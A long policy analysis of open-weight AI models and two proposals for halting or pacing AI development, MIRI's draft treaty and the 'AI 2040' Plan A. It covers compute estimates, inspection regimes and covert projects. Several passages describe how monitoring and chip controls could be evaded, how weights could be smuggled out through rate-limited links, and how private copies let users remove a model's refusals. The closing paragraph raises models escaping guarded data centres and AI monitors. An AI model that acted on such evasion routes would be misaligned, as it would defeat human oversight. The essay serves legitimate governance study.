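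Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads worldwide over the past year. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face report of over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's Qwen team says other developers have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen. Zhang and Ma both write for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an incentive to promote these numbers, but the download counts come from Hugging Face, an American company, and the Korean figures come from a Korean think tank.

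Downloads are a poor measure of dangerous capability. One developer's automated system can download the same file many times, and most people want small models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) found that the most downloaded large-scale model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a specialised video-captioning tool that ByteDance had made from a Qwen model. The figures do show that a huge number of people know how to obtain and adapt Chinese weights, and that a ban on new ones would disrupt much ordinary business.

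Many users never download an open model because another company runs it for them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of them. A government could cut off much of this use by acting against a few hosting companies. It would have more trouble stopping organisations that keep the weights on their own machines.

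Third countries would resist losing access. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. Xi Jinping has encouraged third countries to rely on China instead. *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi committed Beijing to supporting open-source models and to providing AI as an "international public good". If Beijing agreed with Washington to stop releasing strong weights, it would break that promise to countries whose support it wants.

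### How many copies third countries could run

The estimate of what third countries could run starts from *AI 2027*'s forecast for August 2027, which leaves them about 17 million H100-equivalents. The total in December 2026 is probably a good deal lower, so the table also shows the result for a tenth of that number.

The number of chips needed to run one copy of a model depends mainly on memory. K2 Think's 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one H100. Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's strongest model in late 2025, takes up 594 gigabytes (Willison, *Kimi K2 Thinking*) and needs eight H100s. K3.1 Pro, like K3, needs at least 18, and using 24 leaves room for users' text.

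| Model | H100s per copy | Copies on 17 million chips | Copies on 1.7 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | 1 | 17 million | 1.7 million |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 | 2.1 million | 210,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 | 710,000 | 71,000 |

These are upper limits, since most of the chips are used for other work and some are in small or old machines that would be awkward to combine. Newer chips have more memory relative to their processing power, which would raise the numbers somewhat. Small models also run on hardware that nobody counts as AI compute. For example, MBZUAI describes its 32-billion-parameter Horizon model as suitable for laptops.

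Each copy can also serve many people at once. K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights per token, which takes roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 24 of them running at a tenth of their top speed could process over 11,000 tokens per second, enough for about 230 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. A government that devoted 170,000 chips, or 1% of the larger total, to K3.1 Pro could have about 7,000 copies working on 1.6 million tasks at a time. It could use them for tax administration, mass surveillance or a hacking campaign against its neighbours.

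### A few users and a rival laboratory

A small criminal group would need only one of those copies. Luo and colleagues paid about $1.20 an hour per A100, and at that price 24 chips would cost less than $30 an hour. H100s cost more, but a gang that expects to earn money from ransomware could still afford them. Someone seeking advice on a biological weapon might need the model for only a few days. Compute would hardly limit such people, who would be more likely to fail for lack of skill, materials or luck.

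Training a frontier model takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Luong puts the training compute of two 2025 models, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 5 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively. Running at 40% of their top speed, 300 H100s would need about four years to match Qwen3-Max's training and over 130 years to match Grok 4's. So the equipment MBZUAI used for K2 Think's final run could not have produced a frontier model in any useful time.

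The difference matters for inspections. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the 17 million chips in third countries, the 17,000 they missed could run about 700 copies of K3.1 Pro, more than enough for every terrorist group in the world. If those chips were in one well-connected data centre, they could also repeat Qwen3-Max's training in less than a month, so a secret project could still build a 2025-quality model from scratch. Repeating Grok 4's training would take the same chips more than two years.

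Competing at AI research would be harder still, because a laboratory needs chips for thousands of experiments as well as for the final training run. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about 17 million H100-equivalents in August 2027, a thousand times the number of missing chips. If progress is proportional to compute, as assumed earlier, a secret project with 17,000 chips and a model as useful for research as Agent-2 would advance at 0.3% of the pace that human researchers could manage with OpenBrain's full fleet. This may underestimate small projects, which can concentrate on ideas that need little compute, but the estimate would have to be hundreds of times too low for such a project to be a serious rival.

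A large country that held a tenth of all the chips in third countries and ran the same model would do better, reaching about 30% of that human pace, and could narrow the gap with a frontier that had stopped advancing. If all the third countries pooled their chips, they would have as much compute as OpenBrain. They don't do this in *AI 2027*, and it would be difficult to organise among governments that don't trust one another, but an agreement that froze American and Chinese development for many years would give them a strong reason to try.

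## A draft treaty that caps training

In November 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence in every country, including those that a deal between the United States and China would not bind. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the halt last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign the treaty.

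The treaty would cap the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones. It can therefore work only if the weights already in circulation are not too dangerous, which was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now.

### The limits on training and chips

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. The treaty would limit the compute used in each training run, with stricter limits for models that already exist when it takes effect.

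| FLOP in one run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

To get a training run approved, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

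These limits are low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly six times, so nobody could train another model on either scale. A reader on LessWrong objected that the limits are below the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) and California's law (10²⁶). A member of the MIRI team replied that they had focused largely on safety rather than political feasibility. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the cap as a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

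Governments would enforce the cap by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and put it in a facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Clusters below the limit could stay unregistered, as long as nobody linked them together or used them for banned training. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many, and partly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

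### Models that are already public

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Scher and colleagues expect that developers will have released the weights of many of these models, and they accept that governments can't stop people from using them. They think governments can still prevent large modifications to the models, so their draft treaty sets a separate cap on further training.

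No article of the draft bans publishing weights. An appendix suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open weights, to reduce risks such as biological weapons. The treaty would forbid publishing banned research, but that rule covers new methods and does not clearly apply to a model that already exists. A company with an unreleased model could apparently still publish it after the treaty took effect. The treaty would therefore keep the best model anyone had trained at its current level, but the best public model could still catch up to it.

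### Kimi K3.1 Pro on a dozen chips

Under the treaty, someone could legally run K3.1 Pro on 12 of Nvidia's H200 chips without registering them. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the cluster would count as 12 H100-equivalents, too few to require registration. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100, which gives the cluster about 1.7 terabytes, enough to hold K3.1 Pro's 1.4 terabytes of weights. At a tenth of their top speed, the chips could process nearly 6,000 tokens per second.

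The cluster limit is based on operations and doesn't cover memory. Eighteen of Nvidia's H20s, which are slower than H100s, could hold K3.1 Pro but would count as fewer than three H100-equivalents. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a follow-up by one of the treaty's drafters, mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, though as a defence against training spread over many sites.

The owner could also fine-tune K3.1 Pro. By the rule of thumb used for Sea-Lion, each token takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations, so the owner could train the model on 16 billion tokens before needing approval and 160 billion before reaching the ban. The table applies the limits to some of the projects described earlier. The times assume 16 H100s running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

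| Training job | FLOP | Under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro on 300 million tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | Unrestricted | 3 hours |
| DeepScaleR | At most 4 × 10²¹ | Unrestricted | 3 days |
| Sea-Lion, from Qwen3 | 2 × 10²² | Needs approval | 15 days |
| Largest legal further training | 10²³ | Needs approval | 73 days |
| Qwen3-Max from scratch | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Banned | 30 years |

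The first row uses as much text as O'Brien and colleagues did in their longest attack on filtered models. Memory would restrict an owner of 12 H200s more than the treaty would. Training all of K3.1 Pro's weights takes several times as much memory as running it, so the owner would have to train a small set of added weights or choose a smaller model.

An owner of 12 chips could pass 10²² FLOP in about ten days and would probably get away with doing so without approval. The chips would draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues do not count on satellites or power monitoring to find even a cluster of 16 H100s. They rely more on mandatory reporting, sting operations and watching the black market, none of which would catch someone who had bought 12 chips legally and told nobody. MIRI admits that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably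 monitorable", though it thinks somebody might notice a run that lasted two years. The cap applies to each run, so a final treaty would also have to count successive runs on the same model together. Otherwise a user could split one long run into several legal ones.

### Why old weights can stay in use

The treaty is meant to prevent a model that nobody has built yet, so governments can leave a published model alone if it meets three conditions: it cannot cause a catastrophe itself, it cannot do much of the research that leads to a model that could, and it cannot be modified to do either. Barnett calls a model that fails any of these conditions "catastrophically dangerous". If every published model meets them, millions of copies can keep running without bringing superintelligence much closer, and governments gain nothing by trying to recall them.

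A cap on training is also much easier to enforce than a limit on running models, since a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, by Barnett's figures, but only a few to run. But the cap would not stop criminals from using published models such as K3.1 Pro for hacking. It would only keep later models from being much better at it.

Once a model that fails the tests is public, capping training is no longer enough. Governments would have to control every cluster that could run the model, and such a cluster can be as small as the 12 H200s in the example. Barnett rates even training such a model as almost impossible to reverse. A developer that deleted the weights could not prove to other governments that no copy survived, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

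The signing date therefore matters, because it determines which models stay outside the treaty's control. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. In November 2025, MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect in one to two years, and a year has passed. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro, and METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

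Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right and open models stay six months behind, an open-weight equivalent would appear between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It would appear later if the gap widened. If governments signed the treaty after a company had trained such a model but before anyone had published one, they would need to ban publication, which the draft does not do, and they would need convincing evidence that nobody had stolen the closed weights. If they signed after publication, they would have to police small clusters all over the world.

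### How better algorithms weaken the cap

A cap on FLOP limits capability only as long as training methods stay the same. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies three rates to Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It shows how long it would be before a developer could match Grok 4 within the treaty's cap, and before someone could match it by running 16 H100s for a year.

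| Yearly fall in compute needed | Within 10²⁴ FLOP | On 16 H100s in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because some of the most important innovations help less in small training runs than in large ones. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

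The draft treaty would restrict research as well as compute, and differs on this point from the AI Futures Project's later Plan A. The restrictions would cover ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. If someone found a better method anyway, the list of approved techniques would keep it out of supervised training runs, and the technical body could lower the thresholds.

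Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalising this research would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 1.5 years in the table would become at least 15. On these numbers, the research ban matters more than the cap's exact level for keeping the cap useful. But Scher acknowledges that the guess is speculative, and it depends on people believing they would be caught.

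### Objections to the research ban

Scher concedes that much of the banned research would be hard to detect. About half of the innovations that went into two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable". But Scher argues that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. Scher lists 28 such measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects.

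This is a reasonable answer while people do the research. Scher warns that once AI can do it, a secret project will need compute but no human experts. It would also need a capable enough model, which it could download if one were public. A research ban is therefore compatible with open weights only while open models are bad at AI research. Scher adds a measure that the 2025 draft lacks, which is to keep models that can do AI research from spreading by improving security at companies and regulating the release of weights.

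Others may object that banning research is wrong in itself, or that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by centralising chips and tracking scientists. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop superintelligence. Although they admit that governments could abuse these powers, they argue that superintelligence would be worse because between one and ten people might control it. Readers who expect superintelligence soon will find this persuasive, but it gives the rest little reason to accept the surveillance.

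### Objections on enforcement

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more basic objection by a critic named Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". On this view, governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. The paper also warns that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers to stay below reporting thresholds, and cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

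Barnett answers that the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so governments would not have to watch every computer. If training across small sites improved, governments could lower the cluster limit or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett accepts that a lower limit would make monitoring harder and more intrusive, and that skilled adversaries might hide their traffic.

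A reader of MIRI's post thought that superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, which no government could police. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would not withstand a successful new approach to AI that needed far less compute, so they have to rely on the research ban to prevent one.

Governments might also cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they expect clusters of under 100 to be hard to find. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register everything above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100.

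A country that suspected another of a violation could request an inspection. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. The consensus rule would let the United States and China each veto an inspection on its own territory, though a veto would at least alert the other side. The drafters also count on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum.

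### States that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they expect another developer would catch up in a couple of years. They want the treaty to make staying out unattractive. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, but their use would be monitored. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its registered clusters.

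If any country, even one that had never signed, appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The drafters argue that the right of self-defence covers such attacks, though they note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

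An export ban would take years to weaken a country that already had plenty of chips. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. A country outside the treaty could also start from K3.1 Pro and ignore the cap on further training. However, satellites could probably find a data centre of that size, and its government would have something to lose, so threats might deter it. Threats against governments would do much less to stop a criminal with a dozen chips, whether or not the criminal's country had signed.

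## AI 2040: Plan A, a deal that bans new advanced open weights

MIRI's draft treaty would stop large training runs and leave published models alone. In July 2026 AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, recommended nearly the reverse in *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues. In this scenario, companies keep training stronger models under supervision but reportedly stop publishing the weights of advanced ones. The United States and China sign the deal in 2029, before superintelligence exists, whereas the treaty in the slowdown ending came after it. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than AI Futures Project says it would have without the deal.

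The team recommends the deal, which they call Plan A. They don't expect governments to adopt it, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did.

### Terms of the deal

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed co-author, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of new AI chips. The few companies that design these chips and the few factories that make them are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments would tell the factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check.

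They would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would help find many of the others. The team estimates that this search would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would have to move them to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls whitesites. Each government could see what the other's companies were doing there. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready.

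The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), a supplement to the scenario, divides these sites into research data centres, where companies train models and run experiments, and inference data centres, where they serve customers and may run only models on an approved list. Weights can move from research data centres to inference data centres, but nowhere else.

In 2029 the governments halt nearly all large-scale AI research for about six months. From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the best human experts. Millions or billions of copies then work on alignment and other problems inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, if people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control of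 things like nuclear weapons, and the AIs begin an intelligence explosion.

To discourage cheating, each country would make its data centres vulnerable to attack by the other. Either could destroy the other's chips, but would lose its own in return. AI 2040: Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

Other countries would join later as observers with little voting power. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander thinks their agreement is not strictly necessary because no other country can do much with AI. This underrates countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which already publishes its own models. Controlling the chip factories would limit how many new chips such countries could buy, but inspectors would still need their help to find existing chips.

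### What a project with 1.5% of the chips could do

Plan A assumes that both governments cheat as much as they can. Alexander therefore supposes that China has hidden 1.5% of its chips from inspectors and is using them to build a dangerous military AI. The team calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

The team assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, ten times the roughly 20 million in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the team's projections, projects that China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. At that share, China would have 30 million, and 1.5% of that is 450,000, close to the 500,000 that the team allows a covert project.

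A covert project with 500,000 chips could repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4 in about a month. But in early 2029 about half of the world's AI compute, or 100 million H100-equivalents, goes into research and development. That is 200 times what the covert project has, so the project could run far fewer experiments.

How much this slows the project depends on how research speed rises with compute. The table uses a much simpler model than the team's. It assumes that the open race would reach superintelligence one year after the deal's date, and that the covert project has to make the same progress alone.

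| How research speed rises with compute | Covert project's relative speed | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1/200 | 200 years |
| With the square root | 1/14 | 14 years |
| With the cube root | 1/6 | 6 years |

The square-root row comes closest to the team's answer, so the estimate is plausible. But it is sensitive to how much compute matters, and if compute matters less than that row assumes, the project could finish well before 2040. The hidden share of chips matters less than one might expect, because under the square-root rule, doubling it to 3% cuts the time only from 14 years to 10.

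Difficulty replacing worn-out chips would also slow the covert project, while the inspected data centres kept growing. The team expects lie detectors and monitoring to improve enough by 2040 to rule out any such project. A government that did build a superintelligence in secret might still need factories and robots to use it against a rival, and these would be hard to hide.

Cheating inside the inspected sites may be a bigger problem. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every chip-hour they use and publish how much goes into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that basic logs would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise forbidden research. They think further measures could keep the error around 6%. If a country could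 divert 6% of its compute to forbidden research unnoticed, it would gain four times as much as by hiding 1.5% of its chips.

### The ban on new open weights

This account of the ban is second-hand. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, reports that Plan A would ban any "further advanced open-weight models". One of the scenario's writers mentioned "the open-weights ban" in a reply in the comments, without disputing the description. Neither the critique nor the reply gives a threshold for "advanced".

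The *Transparency Plan* gives reasons for keeping weights secure, though it discusses leaks rather than deliberate releases. Leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse more likely, but the team adds that "Neither of these are necessarily fatal". They think security will probably become necessary once models match the best human experts in general. A ban could use the same threshold, but it is a high one, since a model could help someone make a biological weapon long before it matched experts at everything.

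The critic's word "further" suggests that models published before the deal would stay legal, and neither the critic nor the reply mentions a recall. As with MIRI's treaty, how dangerous the exempted models were would then depend on when the deal was signed. If open models stayed six months behind the frontier until 2029, the best exempted model would match the frontier of 2028, about two years before superintelligence on the scenario's timeline.

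The team's later forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 makes this worse, because an open-weight equivalent would probably be released before a signing in 2029. The team chose that date to make the scenario concrete, and it wants something like Plan A soon. Each year of delay would add stronger public models that the ban could not remove.

Plan A would also limit private use of the models in the data centres. The Transparency Plan allows zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no record of a conversation, but in its strict form only for models behind the frontier. The critique reports three worldwide caps:

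| Privacy of the conversations | Cap in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention, for consumers | 100,000 |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion |

The strictly private share would be about a millionth of the total. By the same estimate as for third countries, 100,000 chips running a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could serve about a million simultaneous conversations worldwide. Anyone else who wanted real privacy would have to run an old open model on a private machine.

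Researchers would lose less than ordinary users. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes Plan A as letting anyone run any experiment that an AI company's researcher could run, including fine-tuning. An academic could buy time in a research data centre and study a half-trained frontier model, which even open-weight developers seldom allow today. But the resulting weights would stay in the data centre, so this access would not help a government ministry that wanted a model the US and China could not switch off.

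### Public algorithms, locked weights

Under a policy called total research transparency, Plan A would publish research on how to build AI but restrict access to the finished models. Weights, some training data and a few other secrets would go into a database that no human could view directly. Code, experiments and the models' written reasoning would go into a second database, from which anyone could request information. To keep people from smuggling weights out, the operators would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, auction the capacity, and copy everything that left to a public archive.

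Alexander's claim that stealing weights through such a connection would take decades is too optimistic for today's models. At one megabyte per second, K3.1 Pro's 1.4 terabytes would take only 16 days. The transfer would take twenty years only if the weights were about 630 terabytes, 450 times as large. Theft would be harder than the transfer time alone implies, because a thief would have to outbid everyone else for the whole connection and disguise the weights as something harmless. But for protecting a model of K3.1 Pro's size, the auction and the public archive would be more important than the speed limit.

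The team wants algorithms published mainly because it thinks governments and companies would then make better decisions. Outsiders could check companies' claims that a model was safe, so regulators would not depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate. The next most important reason is that publication would make it much harder for companies and governments to abuse their power, for example by secretly training a model to be loyal to them. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better method if their rivals could read about it immediately. The team accepts that publication will help covert projects because it worries more about bad regulation.

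The alternatives would also leak algorithmic progress. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work in a secure area but could go home, taking what they remembered with them. "Algorithmic security" would bar them from leaving or sending messages out. The team roughly estimates the share of progress that would leak under each design. The last two columns add those shares to the simple model above, assuming that public and supervised research proceeds at a tenth of the speed it would have without a deal.

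| Design | Share leaked | Covert project, square-root rule | Covert project, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 7 years | 14 years |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 8 years | 19 years |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 12 years | 53 years |
| No new research | 0% | 14 years | 200 years |

Letting researchers go home removes most of the protection that secrecy could offer, so publishing everything makes only a modest further difference. Doing less research helps more, so the team wants most improvement in the 2030s to come from bigger training runs, which a covert project can't copy, and wants governments to limit progress in algorithms. If governments failed and algorithms advanced at half their usual speed, a covert project would reach superintelligence in about three years even under the proportional rule.

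Publishing algorithms while locking up weights is consistent if compute is scarce. A covert project can use a published algorithm only if it has enough chips to apply it, but a thief with a few dozen chips can use stolen weights at once. Weights are also easier to protect, because a person can memorise an algorithm but not a terabyte of numbers. Oza, a commenter on LessWrong, called open algorithms, closed weights and monitored inference "the right balance".

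The distinction does not hold for models that are already public. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040* objected that people could use newly published techniques to raise existing open-weight models to dangerous levels. Moonshot's progress from K3 to K3.1 Pro shows how much further training can add to a finished model. Under Plan A, a recipe for the next gain would be public, and applying that recipe to an old open model would take far less compute than training a new one. The same commenter thought *AI 2040* overstated how much publication would discourage racing, since a company can still profit from being first.

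Capabilities could also leak through a model's outputs. The team wants the public to keep using frontier models, and a covert project could distil a model from their answers. The project would not get the original weights and would still need chips, but it could avoid redoing some of the work that the locked database is supposed to protect.

Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, thought researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons, but would let people keep using widely deployed models. One of the scenario's writers replied that such limits would help in some ways but make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and said they were open to the limits if politicians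 were willing. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, covert projects could use much less of the published research than the table assumes.

A participant asked how secrecy would keep the deal stable if both governments knew of the efficient method, since either could then run a superintelligence without the other noticing. This is a good objection to sharing algorithms between the two governments but not with the public. However, it does not justify total transparency, which would give the method to both governments and everyone else.

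### Whether China would sign

The LessWrong critique argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it covers in detail how the countries would watch and threaten each other but hardly covers how they would settle disputes. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

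The critic doubts that governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would end, and asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, since radar can detect a launch, but in AI the signal might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government could also destroy the other side's chips for unrelated reasons, for example if its own economy depended less on chips.

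The scenario's writer answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The writer thinks even improvised bargaining with full information would be better than the present situation. That may be so, but the reply doesn't address the critic's point that the gap could stop governments from signing at all. The ban on open weights would be an early test, because someone would have to decide which models counted as advanced. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so nearly any threshold would hurt them more than it would hurt their American competitors.

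*AI 2040* assumes that China would want a deal because it is losing the race and has less compute to catch up with. The critic put the American lead at about eight months and was unsure whether it would grow, whether it would lead to dominance, or whether Beijing would see the danger in time. China also leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other fields that matter to a confident power. The writer conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but noted that the United States would then have more reason to sign.

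K3.1 Pro's results strengthen the critic's case a little, since Beijing may not feel that it is losing if Chinese companies nearly match the best released models. The chip shortage supports the team's case, but the deal would require Beijing to give up the foreign influence it gains from open models, which Xi has promised to support. Plan A offers other countries access to AI through the deal, which could partly offset that loss, but China would have to share the credit with Washington.

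### Surveillance and the team's concession

The critic's remaining objection is that Plan A would make mass surveillance technically trivial. Nearly all AI would run in data centres where governments could physically access the traffic in readable form. In the scenario, businesses, engineers and politicians would rely on AI for almost everything, so access to the traffic would reveal almost everything they did. Nothing in the plan would force either government to honour the promise of zero data retention, and the rest of the deal would work without it. Another commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could agree to the same plan without the privacy.

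Verification doesn't have to involve reading everyone's conversations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes taps on network cables that send records to isolated machines, where checkers examine a random sample. Mathematical proofs might eventually let checkers confirm, without seeing the contents, that a data centre ran only approved models. This could reduce routine snooping, but a government that controlled the building could still install something more intrusive.

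The team defends Plan A mostly by comparing it with the alternatives. The writer argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative the scenario considers except Plan S, a shutdown of large-scale AI research similar to MIRI's proposal. More companies in more countries would have frontier AI under Plan A, and the public could see how they trained it. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026), a reply to another critic, the team grants that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback if one expects them to behave badly.

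The ban makes the surveillance objection much stronger, because a model on one's own machine is the only form of private AI that doesn't depend on anyone's promise. The writer seemed to recognise this, and conceded in the same reply that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and with far more private inference. The writer meant that the altered plan would still beat the alternatives proposed so far, which is a lower standard than being safe.

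### Ten years without the ban

The concession is reasonable in the first years of the deal. Nearly all large clusters would be under inspection and could run only approved models, so a newly published model would have few places to run at scale. If inspectors missed 1.5% of chips worldwide, about 3 million H100-equivalents would remain uninspected, but most of their owners would not be trying to build superintelligence. The strongest new models would be only a little better than those already public, so a ban would prevent little additional harm.

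Open weights would matter more each time the governments raised the ceiling. At present, open models trail the frontier because their developers have fewer chips and don't know all of their rivals' methods. Under Plan A, the methods would be public and the leaders would have to wait at the ceiling, so dozens of companies could catch up. If any of them could publish their weights, open models would barely lag the frontier, and anyone could download a model at the new ceiling soon after each increase.

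By the mid-2030s, a covert project could download a model as capable as the best human experts. In *AI 2027*, getting from Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, to superintelligence takes about three months. The covert project would have to cover only that last stretch. At one-fourteenth of the open race's speed, this would take three and a half years, so a project that began in 2035 could finish before 2040. Under the proportional rule, it would take 50 years, and the team's reply would still hold. Unless compute matters a great deal, the published weights remove most of the safety margin.

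Misuse would need much less compute than that. The Transparency Plan requires data centres to keep records when people use AI in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Someone running an expert-level model on private chips would leave no such record and could remove the model's refusals. The governments in the scenario also want publicly released models to be bad at AI research, but fine-tuning might restore that ability.

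The concession conflicts most directly with the reason for pausing in the mid-2030s. Alexander explains that people would not yet know whether the models of that time were aligned. The argument that they could be used safely depends on keeping them in data centres they can't escape, with other AIs watching everything they do. If a company published the weights, copies could run outside those data centres and without that monitoring.

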